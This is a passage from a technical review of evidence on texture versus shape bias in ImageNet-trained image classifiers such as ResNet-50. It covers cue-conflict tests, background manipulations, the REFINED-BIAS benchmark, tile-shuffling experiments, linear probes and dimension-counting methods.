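The correction also narrows the gap between AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet's shape bias is almost twice ResNet-50's in the original figures, but the gap is only about three points with PyTorch copies of both. The original figures are therefore weak evidence that the older design is much more sensitive to shape. VGG-16 is clearly below the other two in every row, so its design may well matter. GoogLeNet's 31.2% comes from a Caffe copy only, and PyTorch's standard collection did not yet include the network when Geirhos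 and colleagues ran their experiments.

Each shape-bias figure measures one trained copy of a network. For a standard ResNet-34, *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports 21.2% and Kim and colleagues (2026) report 26.0%. Kim and colleagues also compared many ways of training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Eight newer recipes raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to as much as 80.3%, but left its shape bias between 18.6% and 21.7%. Adversarial training, which alters the training images slightly in ways designed to cause errors, raised the shape bias to as much as 73.8%. A shape bias of 22% is therefore a fair summary of ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training, but not of the architecture in general.

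### How much the result covers

On these 1,200 images, when ordinary ImageNet-trained networks output either the texture or the shape category, they output the texture category more often. Almost every later measurement agrees. But they don't necessarily name the texture in most of the images, because some of their answers match neither category. The match rate from *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* implies that ResNet-50 named the texture in about 628 images (52%), the shape in 180 and neither in 392. Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 named the texture in only 48%.

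Even these counts depend on restricting the network to 16 categories. Kim and colleagues also tested convolutional networks with all 1,000 ImageNet classes allowed. On average, the top class then matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so for most images it matched neither. The restriction does not create the preference for texture, though, because ResNet-50's shape bias hardly changed without it, going from 22.2% to 19.4%.

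## Do the cue-conflict images favour texture by their construction?

The construction of the cue-conflict images favours texture to a considerable extent. In the standard images, the texture covers the whole picture and the object fills only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) turned the background white, and the shape bias of an unchanged ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. Critics have also objected to the legibility of the two cues, the score and the way people gave their answers. Those objections matter more for the comparison between networks and people than for the finding that networks name the texture.

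### Texture across the whole picture

Wolff and Wolff suspected that texture takes up too much of the image because it also covers the background. They used PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50 and the original scoring procedure, and changed only the images. They report the shape bias and the share of answers that matched either cue. The match rates below follow from those two numbers.

| Change to the images | Shape matches | Texture matches | Neither | Shape bias |
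|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21.4% |
| Landscape as background | 32% | 26% | 41% | 55.2% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66.3% |
| White background, incomplete objects left out | 48% | 18% | 34% | 72.8% |
| White background, object at half size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 87.7% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89.1% |

With a white background, ResNet-50 classified images by shape three times as often, recognising many shapes that it had missed when the texture ran past the edge of the object. The rotation-trained ResNet-50's score, by contrast, rose mainly because it classified fewer images by texture. When Wolff and Wolff gradually faded the original background back in, the preference for texture rose roughly linearly.

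Burgert and colleagues make the same objection and point to the way these networks add up local evidence. In ResNet-50 the score of a class is the average of the scores at 49 positions, and a background position counts as much as one on the object. If an object covers 20 of the positions, a texture that fills the picture can add evidence at all 49, while a texture confined to the object adds it mainly at those 20. (Each position can draw on a wide area, so the division isn't that clean.)

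A white background also gives the object a crisp outline, as in the source photographs, so part of the gain may come from the outline rather than the missing texture. The landscape version partly tests this, because its outlines are less clean. The score still rose to 55.2%, which suggests that removing the texture matters a good deal, but this is close to an even split and not a clear preference for shape.

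The 87.7% is weaker evidence than it looks. Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects because halving an object's width halves the length of its contours but quarters its area, so texture loses more than shape. At half size, though, the network named the texture in only 7% of the pictures, close to the roughly 6% expected from guessing among 16 categories. The texture was almost unreadable, so little conflict remained. Full-size objects on a white background are the better comparison, because the network still named both shape and texture well above chance.

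The main experiments in the same paper suggest that size matters for any kind of cue. Wolff and Wolff drew ten simple features on black: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class was a pair of features, such as a plus sign with a banded patch, and they trained a small ResNet-18 on five classes at a time. They then showed it features from two different classes together and recorded which class it chose. Features with more pixels won more often, and when the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed. A feature also won less often if its colour varied during training, if it resembled another feature, or if it was missing from some pictures of its class. With these factors held equal, the networks showed no strong preference for shape, texture or colour. However, they were not trained on ImageNet, so this result is only weak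 evidence about the effects of ImageNet training.

No amount of texture in a picture is neutral, so a shape bias of 22% describes ResNet-50 together with this set of images. The textured background does less to explain the difference between people and networks, because people saw the same pictures and still named the shape.

### Texture inside the object only

If the background were the whole explanation, the preference should disappear in pictures where only the object has texture. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports an early test of this. The researchers took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, and filled each with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. They then gave the images to VGG-19, which is closely related to VGG-16.

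A 2023 paper by the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the outcome by saying that the networks classified such pictures by texture, but the numbers are less decisive. VGG-19 gave the texture class a higher probability than the shape class in 23 pictures and a lower one in 17. Forty tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in ten. VGG-19's top answer, out of 1,000 classes, matched the shape five times and the texture four times.

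The average also combines very different results for the two halves of the set. Shape beat texture for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. The network gave the correct shape class an average probability of 17.9% for man-made objects and 1.75% for animals, while the texture class got between 3% and 4% in both groups. The researchers suggest that a network may learn in training to discount texture for man-made objects, because a sofa can have any covering while a leopard's fur is always much the same. Another explanation they consider is that an animal's outline changes with every pose.

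So this experiment doesn't show that texture dominates once it is confined to the object. Geirhos and colleagues' filled-silhouette control is better evidence that it does, since all four of their networks still favoured texture, though less strongly than before. Wolff and Wolff answer that a filled silhouette lacks the contours inside the object, which style transfer preserves, so their white-background pictures are a fairer test of shape. The argument is reasonable, but style transfer also blends the texture with the object's own shading, which may make the texture harder to recognise than it is in a clean cut-out. When texture is confined to the object, the cue that networks favour seems to depend on how the experimenter combined the two, and a strong preference for texture appears only when texture fills the frame.

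### How well can people and networks see the two cues?

People often can't name the texture in these pictures. When asked to, they got it right in 14.2% of cases in the original experiment and in 42% in the online survey by Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues also measured agreement among their participants using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

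In other pictures, the shape has almost disappeared. Kim and colleagues show two examples, a keyboard with elephant texture and a bear with clock texture. Style transfer has no setting that makes the two cues equally strong, so one is often much stronger than the other.

Illegible textures probably inflate the human score, but they affect the networks much less. ResNet-50 named the texture in about half of the pictures, more often than people who were trying to name it, so the textures are evidently clear enough for ResNet-50.

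A more serious worry about the network results is that the "texture" also contains colour and pieces of contour, as Burgert and colleagues point out. In one of their examples, an airplane has a texture made of clocks that are still recognisable. To look for such leaks, Kim and colleagues ranked the classes by how well networks recognised them in different kinds of picture. The ranking for shape in the cue-conflict images resembled the ranking for edge drawings, but not the one for silhouettes. The ranking for texture partly resembled the rankings for pure shape pictures, as one would expect if shape had leaked into the texture.

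There is some evidence that the texture and shape labels still capture different things. Hermann and colleagues took a network restricted to patches 17 pixels wide and trained it on the cue-conflict images, once to name the texture and once to name the shape. It learned the texture task better, so naming the shape seems to require structure too large for a small patch. A texture match on these images is therefore best read as a match to whatever small-scale features were copied by style transfer, including colours and small shapes.

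### What the ratio and the 16 categories hide

Because shape bias is a ratio, it can rise while a network gets worse at recognising anything. Kim and colleagues lowered the number of bits used to store the weights of several ResNets from 32 to as few as 2, which reduces the memory a network needs but eventually ruins it. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, yet the shape bias rose, probably because a failing network's answers are more random, and random answers pull a low score towards 50%.

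They also object to the restriction to 16 categories. On average, it raised their convolutional networks' shape matches from 4% to 20% and texture matches from 21% to 30%.

The restricted averages are hard to reconcile with the scores of individual networks in the same paper. Rates of 20% and 30% would mean a shape bias of 40%, but only one of the 14 convolutional networks scores above 30%. The averages may have been counted differently. The individual scores show the restriction's effect more directly. With all classes allowed, shape bias fell in 13 of the 14 networks, including from 26.4% to 20.0% in AlexNet and from 11.3% to 9.9% in VGG-16. The restriction therefore exaggerates how often networks recognise either cue, but makes most of them look slightly less biased towards texture.

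### REFINED-BIAS, a test with one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues built a replacement without cue conflicts, called REFINED-BIAS. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. Each class has 300 pictures. For the shape pictures, a program cuts out the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, it takes patches from inside the object, to exclude the outline, and rearranges them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

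The score uses the whole list of classes. If the correct class comes $r_i$-th in the network's ranking for picture $i$, the network earns $1/r_i$ for that picture, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average over the $N$ pictures of that cue:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A correct class ranked second scores 0.5 and one ranked hundredth scores 0.01, whereas ordinary accuracy gives both zero. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. BagNet-33 in the table is one of Brendel and Bethge's networks that use only small image patches, here 33 pixels wide.

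| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 23% | 6% |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39% | 26% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% | 22% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 55% | 29% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 57% | 50% |

BagNet-33 strongly favours texture, as it should. ResNet-50 recognises both cues about equally well, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that it doesn't depend strongly on texture.

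REFINED-BIAS measures something different from the cue-conflict test, because a network can be equally sensitive to each cue alone and still strongly prefer one of them when they conflict. The made-up network whose features were a shape number of ±1 and a texture number of ±10 answers correctly when given only a shape or only a texture, so REFINED-BIAS would put it at 50%. In a conflict, it would still follow the texture every time.

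The balance also depends on which classes the researchers picked. They chose classes in which one cue is especially distinctive. When they repeated their comparison of training methods with less distinctive classes, the results became mixed and mostly lost statistical significance.

To validate REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently. They expected four families of training methods to increase the preference for shape, for instance by distorting textures in the training pictures. All four did so on REFINED-BIAS. On the cue-conflict images, only texture distortion clearly increased it, and the family that mixes or masks parts of training pictures shifted the preference slightly towards texture.

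The results of the two tests differ most for adversarially trained networks. One such network has a shape bias of 73.8% on the cue-conflict images, the highest of all 32, but its shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS is 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the standard ResNet-50. Taken at face value, the REFINED-BIAS score means that this network is worse than average at recognising shapes.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the cue-conflict score is misleading here, because adversarial training uses changes too faint to see, which shouldn't affect shape or texture. That premise is open to doubt, because a network that has learned to ignore faint changes in fine detail might well give less weight to fine texture. Their shape pictures, which are white contours on black, are also unlike any training photograph. Geirhos and colleagues distrusted their own line drawings for the same reason. Kim and colleagues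 reply that convolutional networks name 46% of the shape pictures correctly, so the pictures can't be too unfamiliar. The figure for texture is 63%, and both figures are averages over networks.

REFINED-BIAS shows that a network with a high shape bias may not recognise shape well, but it gives less reason to doubt that networks favour texture on the original images.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

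The outline icons on the original response screen may have encouraged people to answer by shape, but they can't have affected the networks. Burgert and colleagues, who raised that objection, used ordinary photographs instead of cue-conflict images in their own experiment. They weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

They used 50 ImageNet photographs for each of the 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence. They cut each photograph into tiles and shuffled them, using nine tiles about 75 pixels wide to disrupt what they call global shape and 36 tiles about 37 pixels wide to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths fur while leaving strong edges in place. They removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty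 people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph.

The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the untouched photographs. The second ResNet-50 has the same design but a newer training recipe. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent convolutional network, and CLIP was trained on images paired with text.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture filtered | Colour removed |
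|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters when the tiles were small. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

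Some of their further results support them. When two cues were weakened, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. The texture filter can also greatly reduce accuracy where texture is important, as it did for ResNet-50s trained on satellite images, in which fields and housing estates look much like textures.

### Does "not biased towards texture" follow?

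Burgert and colleagues distinguish preference, which the cue-conflict test measures, from reliance, which they measure. They note that a network may follow a cue in a conflict because it is conspicuous and still classify normal photographs well without it. The made-up network behaves this way, since erasing the texture does not lower its accuracy.

The human results support the same point. People kept 97% of their accuracy when the global shape was scrambled, so by this measure they hardly rely on it, yet they choose shape when the cues conflict. The 80% for ResNet-50 is therefore no better as evidence against a texture bias than the 97% is as evidence against a shape bias in people.

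Even as a comparison of reliance, the test is uneven, because it removes more of the shape than of the texture. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles leaves about 18% of the shape. If losses were proportional to the amount removed, filtering out 82% of the texture would make ResNet-50 lose about 35% of its accuracy instead of 20%. That is still only half of the 72% it lost when the small tiles were shuffled, so the ranking would not change, but the losses may not be proportional.

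Shuffling also leaves a grid of false edges. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the same grid lines over unshuffled photographs. With 16 tiles, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 81% of its original accuracy, and shuffling reduced it to 55%. With 64 tiles, the figures were 54% and 7%. The lines could therefore account for roughly 40% to 50% of the loss from shuffling, although they also interrupt a few real contours. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its accuracy under the finest grid lines, so newer networks may do better partly because they tolerate false edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some modern training recipes alter pictures in ways that resemble shuffled tiles.

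Two choices in the set-up also affect the figures. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%, a threshold that didn't apply to people. Without this threshold, the 28% rises to 36% and the 80% to 84%. The photographs were also unusually easy, so a network may have had more evidence than it needed. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the texture filter left 62% of accuracy on average and the small tiles left 24%. Texture therefore matters more when the task includes telling one breed of dog from another, but local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

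The largest difficulty is that the two papers define "texture" differently. Burgert and colleagues use it to mean fine surface detail and repeating patterns, and they count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture. A network that responds to the outline of each small bottle therefore relies on local shape under the first definition and on texture under the second. Geirhos and colleagues contrast texture with *global* shape, and the two papers agree fairly well about global shape, because the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with nine tiles in the wrong places.

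Both also fit the last experiment in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. When the researchers rearranged the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, the networks gave the same answers as before, while people's accuracy fell to 28%. When the researchers kept the overall shape but altered the contour locally, the networks failed and people had no trouble.

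Burgert and colleagues correct the idea that ResNet-50 works mainly from fine surface detail. BagNet-33 reaches 64% accuracy on ImageNet from patches 33 pixels wide, against 76% for ResNet-50, so small patches hold enough information for a good deal of the task. Yet ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when the photographs were divided into 37-pixel tiles. Even allowing for the false edges, it seems to depend on structures too big for those tiles, many of which still fit into a 75-pixel tile. Such a structure could be an animal's eye and muzzle, or one of the clocks in a clock texture.

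## Can an object's shape still be read from the pooled features?

An object's shape can still be read from the late layers of texture-biased networks, far more often than the networks' answers match that shape. Averaging over positions makes shape harder to read but does not seem to erase it. *Exploring the Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann and Kornblith, 2019), an early version of the study by Hermann and colleagues, compares such a network to a fabric salesman who calls an object "velvet" while fully aware that it is also an armchair.

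### The linear probes

For the final version, Hermann and colleagues took an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 that they had trained on ImageNet with centre crops, and froze the weights. They fed the 1,200 cue-conflict images through each network, recorded the output of a late layer, and trained a linear probe on it. If $z$ is the recorded vector, the probe gives category $k$ the probability

$$p(k\mid z)=\frac{\exp(u_k\cdot z+a_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}\exp(u_j\cdot z+a_j)},$$

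and training changes only the weights $u$ and constants $a$. One probe learned to name the shape category and a separate probe learned to name the texture category. Guessing would give 6.25%.

The researchers averaged the results over five splits of the images into training and test sets, each of which kept some of the source photographs out of the training set. For each split, they used the best accuracy a probe reached during training, which slightly inflates the results for all the probes.

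| Layer | Numbers per image | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional output | 9,216 | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, pre-pool features | 100,352 | 66.2% | 80.9% |

Hermann and colleagues report that shape accuracy in ResNet-50 was lower after average pooling than before it, but they show the accuracy for the pooled features only in a chart, without giving a number. In AlexNet, shape was easier to read than texture in all the convolutional layers. Shape accuracy then fell through the fully connected layers, while texture accuracy rose.

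The same ResNet-50 named the shape in 15.7% of the images and the texture in 44.9%. Its final classifier is a linear readout of the pooled features, and 15.7% is well above guessing, which suggests that some shape information remains after average pooling.

The gap between the shape probe's 66.2% and the network's own 15.7% overstates how much shape information the final classifier leaves unused. The higher figure comes from the features before averaging. The network also has to give one answer per image, so a texture match rules out a shape match, while two separate probes can both be right. And the probes were trained on cue-conflict images, whereas the final classifier was trained only on photographs. This last advantage must be large, because the texture probe scored 36 percentage points higher than the network even though the network relies mainly on texture. But the probes roughly doubled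 the texture score and quadrupled the shape score, so training on cue-conflict images is unlikely to explain the whole gap in shape scores.

### How new were the test images?

Hermann and colleagues write that the shape probe had to recognise new examples of each shape. The size of the test set suggests that this was true for only about a quarter of the images. On average, a split put 483 of the 1,200 images into the test set. If a split holds out one of the ten shape photographs and one of the three texture photographs in each category, and every image that uses a held-out photograph goes into the test set, the test set should contain

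$$1-\tfrac{9}{10}\times\tfrac{2}{3}=40\%$$

of the images, or 480, which fits.

Of those 480 images, about 400 have a new texture photograph, but only about 120 have a new shape photograph (40 have both). The shape probe had already trained on the shape photographs in the other 360 or so, combined with different textures.

The texture probe must have been right on at least about 77% of the new textures to reach 80.9% overall, even if it was right on every familiar one. The shape probe's accuracy of about 66% doesn't show that it did better than guessing on new photographs, because a probe that got 86% of the familiar photographs right and guessed on the new ones would score about the same.

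That extreme is unlikely, since features that support ImageNet classification should be partly similar for different cats. Recognising a familiar cat under an unfamiliar texture also requires features that carry information about the cat's shape. But 66.2% may overestimate how well a probe can recognise the shape of a new cat, and AlexNet may score higher for shape than for texture partly because the shape test is easier.

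Burgert and colleagues noted that the texture probe could also use the colours and pieces of contour that come with the textures.

### What the fall after pooling means

Pooling cannot add linearly readable information. The pooled features are averages over 49 positions, so a linear probe on the pre-pool features can match any pooled probe by applying the pooled probe's weights, divided by 49, at every position. It can also use different weights at different positions.

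The smaller probe could easily have done better on new images, though. A pre-pool probe has 1.6 million weights and a pooled probe has about 33,000, and each is trained on about 717 images. With so few images, either could probably fit even random labels perfectly. The pooled probe has less capacity to overfit, yet its shape accuracy was lower. This suggests that the arrangement of the 49 vectors carried useful information about shape.

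Some of the information lost in pooling may have been specific to individual photographs. Style transfer leaves the object in the same place, so a probe trained on the features before pooling can learn where a particular cat's edges are and recognize them under a new texture. Averaging removes the positions, so a probe on the pooled features can't use this shortcut. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in accuracy reflects a loss of general shape information.

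### Counting dimensions

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to measure how much of the feature vector represents each cue, without training a classifier. They defined shape as the object's silhouette, which is narrower than the definition Geirhos and colleagues used. They took single-object photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with hand-drawn object outlines, and used style transfer to render each one in the same five textures.

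From these they formed two kinds of pairs. A shape pair is one photograph in two different textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of object in the same texture. If a unit (one of the 2,048 numbers) responds to shape, its values for the two members of a shape pair should be similar. For unit $i$, with values $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ for the two images, Islam and colleagues compute the correlation over many pairs:

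$$\rho_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i^a,z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i^a)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i^b)}}.$$

The correlation is a proxy for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about the other. If the unit's values are normally distributed, the mutual information is at least $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_i^2)$.

To convert the correlations into a number of dimensions, Islam and colleagues use a rule from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, write the rule with correlations averaged over all $N$ units. The number of dimensions for shape is then

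$$n_{\text{shape}}=N\,\frac{e^{\bar\rho_{\text{shape}}}}{e^{\bar\rho_{\text{shape}}}+e^{\bar\rho_{\text{texture}}}+e^{1}},$$

and likewise for texture. The $e^1$ belongs to a "residual" that stands for everything else and always gets the maximum correlation of 1. The two earlier papers use sums instead of averages, but sums over 2,048 units would differ by hundreds, and the exponentials would then assign practically every dimension to the residual. The published counts must come from something like the averaged form.

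We can use that form to calculate the average correlations from the published counts. BagNet-9 in the table is the version of Brendel and Bethge's network that uses only patches 9 pixels wide.

| Network | Shape dimensions | Texture dimensions | Implied correlation, shape pairs | Implied correlation, texture pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 276 | 841 | −0.22 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 | −0.06 | 0.62 |
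| ResNet-50, stylised ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Islam and colleagues describe the 349 dimensions as neurons that encode shape, but the rule doesn't count neurons. If a vector were unrelated to either cue, its correlations would be zero and the rule would still assign 434 dimensions to each cue, more than the 349 it assigns to shape for the standard ResNet-50.

The correlation for shape pairs can be negative because the two images in a pair never have the same texture. With five textures, a unit that responds only to texture has a correlation of exactly −0.25 across shape pairs. A network made entirely of such units would still get 257 "shape dimensions", close to BagNet-9's 276.

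The correlations are easier to interpret as shares of variance. If $a$ is the share of a unit's variance due to the photograph, the correlation across shape pairs is $a-(1-a)/4$. Solving for $a$ gives about 15% for the standard ResNet-50, 47% after training on stylised images and 3% for BagNet-9. The share due to texture is roughly the correlation across texture pairs, which is 62%, 23% and 90% respectively. These figures assume the averaged rule, but they are plausible for all three networks. By this estimate, texture accounts for about four times as much of the variance in the standard ResNet-50's features as the photograph does.

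This fits the probe results. In the made-up network with a shape number of ±1 and a texture number of ±10, texture accounts for 99% of the variance, but a probe still reads the shape without error. A probe can give a large weight to a direction in which the features vary little, as long as that variation is consistent.

The comparison between networks is more reliable than any single count. When Islam and colleagues checked the absolute numbers with a different method, by looking for units that respond to labelled regions of texture, they found 499 texture units in ResNet-50 instead of 692. Training on stylised images also moved dimensions from texture to shape in AlexNet and VGG-16. In a standard AlexNet, the shape share fell from 21.7% after the last convolutional layer to 18.0% after the second fully connected layer, while the texture share rose from 23.8% to 30.6%. Hermann and colleagues'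 probe results changed in the same directions through these layers.

All these counts concern whether a unit responds similarly to the same photograph in two textures. They don't test whether it responds similarly to two different cats, so a probe provides more evidence about shape as a clue to an object's class.

### Are these the pooled features?

Islam and colleagues' counts very probably describe pooled features, although they never say that they average over positions. They say that they use the representation just before the last linear layer of each network, which in ResNet-50 is the pooled vector, and that the ResNet-50 vector has 2,048 numbers. Without averaging, it would have about 100,000, unless they treated each position as a separate sample. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022), which adapts the method to video, explicitly takes its features after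 global average pooling.

In the other half of the study, Islam and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, called read-outs, to draw the object's outline from a frozen network's features. Drawing an outline requires a grid of positions, so the read-outs must use the pre-pool features rather than the pooled ones.

One kind of read-out separated object from background, and another also had to label each pixel with the object's class. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes. With three-layer read-outs on ordinary photographs, ResNet-50 scored as follows.

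| ResNet-50 | Object or background | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained on stylised ImageNet, frozen | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Trained for this task along with the read-out | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The random network is a control that shows how much a read-out can do by itself. ImageNet training closed 90% of the gap between the random network's score and that of a network trained for the task. After 10 of the 90 passes through the training data, the network had already reached 97% of its final object-or-background score. The last convolutional stage added more information about the object's class than about its outline. With one-layer read-outs, it scored no better than the stage before it at finding the object (70.6 against 70.8) but much better at labelling it (50.9 against 33.9).

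However, a read-out can use texture to find an object, since fur differs from grass. On stylised photographs, the ImageNet network scored 45.7 for finding the object and 8.5 for labelling its pixels, while the network trained on stylised images scored 60.3 and 26.4. The outlines drawn from the ImageNet network's features therefore depended a good deal on texture. The read-outs were trained on ordinary photographs, which may explain some of the drop in scores.

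### Keeping or removing the shape units

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the units they had identified with shape or texture mattered to the read-outs. They ranked the units by mutual information for each cue and trained new read-outs on only the top few per cent. The texture units gave better outlines and labels than the shape units for the ImageNet network, while the shape units did better for the network trained on stylised images. These results support the rankings and are consistent with the idea that the ImageNet network represents objects more by texture than by shape.

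The reverse test, which set the top units to zero without retraining the read-out, gave a much less clear result. Removing 300 units from the ImageNet network lowered the pixel-labelling score from 50.9 to 38.0 for shape units, 37.6 for texture units and 40.0 for residual units. Most of the drop seems to come from losing 300 units of any type. In the network trained on stylised images, the score fell from 53.7 to 25.8 for shape units, 27.9 for texture units and 30.1 for residual units.

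Islam and colleagues take the larger losses in the second network as evidence that it relies more on its shape units. But the starting scores match those of a one-layer read-out for the ImageNet network and a three-layer read-out for the other, so the losses aren't directly comparable. Both tests also concern what a new read-out needs to draw outlines, and the ImageNet network's own classifier, which has a different task, may depend on different units.

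### Information that the classifier never uses

Features can contain information that has no effect on a network's answer. ResNet-50's 1,000 class scores are weighted sums of the 2,048 pooled features, so they depend on at most 1,000 independent directions in the feature space. The features can change along at least 1,048 other independent directions without changing any score. The cue-conflict test uses only the scores for ImageNet classes within its 16 categories, roughly a fifth of the 1,000, so more than 1,800 directions have no effect on the answer. A probe can still use any of them to read shape.

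Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, give a clear example, from a different kind of network, of directions that held information but that the network could do without. They trained small recurrent networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a signal. They could predict the strength of the motion well from a single direction in the network's activity ($R^2=0.77$), and the colour from another ($R^2=0.76$). Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. When they instead removed a 15-dimensional motion subspace, found by a different method, motion accuracy fell by about 39% and colour accuracy hardly changed.

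The cues a linear classifier uses also depend on its training images. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid an artificial texture over small photographs of ten kinds of object and trained linear classifiers on frozen features to identify the object. When the texture matched the object only at chance level in the training images, the classifiers predicted the object's class for 56.9% of conflict images and the texture's class for 4.9%. When the texture always matched in training, they predicted the object's class for 11.4% and the texture's class for 85.5%. These figures are averages over seven kinds of features, including ResNet-50's.

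The same frozen features can therefore support mostly object answers or mostly texture answers. Hermann and colleagues trained their probes on images that paired each shape with many textures, so texture was nearly useless for predicting shape. ImageNet's classifier, by contrast, learned from photographs in which cat fur almost always comes with a cat's outline. A high probe score for shape is therefore compatible with a low rate of shape matches. However, the artificial textures were more uniform than real fur and probably easier to exploit.

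### Newer evidence on pooled features

The two original studies are still the usual evidence on this question. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) cites both to show that a network can still encode shape even when shape doesn't determine its output.

Oliveira and colleagues applied the dimension count to the penultimate layer of 624 ImageNet-trained models, including many transformers. Shape's share of the combined shape and texture dimensions ranged from about 35% to 55%, and its correlation with shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 0.66. Models with a larger shape share therefore tend to answer by shape more often, but this share accounts for less than half of the variation in shape bias ($0.66^2\approx0.44$). Some model families showed no clear relationship.

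Saha and colleagues tested whether content and style can be separated in the averaged features, which is more demanding than testing whether a probe can read each cue. They trained an invertible matrix to transform the features so that one group of coordinates held an image's content (objects and layout) and another held its style (texture, colours and manner of painting). They trained it on photographs repainted in the style of paintings. They then measured how many times more often an image's nearest neighbours shared its content in the content coordinates than in the style coordinates. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

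The ratio was 3.8 for VGG-16, 5.3 for the transformer Swin-Base and 10.1 for the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base, but only 1.17 for ResNet-50. The ratios for style, in the same order, were 11.1, 16.1, 15.3 and 1.17. All the ResNets tested, from 18 to 152 layers, gave similarly poor results. On the cue-conflict images, Swin-Base's content coordinates grouped images by shape class and its style coordinates grouped them by texture class.

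The ResNet result doesn't contradict the probes. An invertible matrix loses no information, so a failed separation cannot show that shape is missing from the pooled features. The method also requires coordinates that hold one property and exclude the other, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that training is sensitive to its settings. But the result means that the clean separation found in other networks can't be assumed for ResNet-50, the network used in most work on texture bias. To test whether image classifiers use the information as well as contain it, researchers could remove the content coordinates and see whether object recognition fails while texture judgments survive. Saha and colleagues leave this test for future work.

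## Do pooled features group cue-conflict images by texture or by shape?

The pooled features of a ResNet-50 trained on class labels group the original cue-conflict images strongly by texture. When the images have a white background, the grouping leans slightly towards shape. Both findings come from comparing feature vectors directly, without the final classifier.

### Five nearest neighbours

For each of the 1,200 cue-conflict images, Hermann and colleagues found the five other images with the closest features by Euclidean distance. They sorted the other images into four groups by whether they shared the image's shape class, its texture class, both or neither. For a knife with elephant skin, a bottle with elephant skin is a texture match and a knife with cat fur is a shape match. The most common group among the five neighbours became the image's label.

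They also left out every image made from the same object photograph or the same texture photograph as the test image. For a knife with elephant-skin texture, a texture match therefore had to come from a different photograph of elephant skin, and a shape match from a different photograph of a knife.

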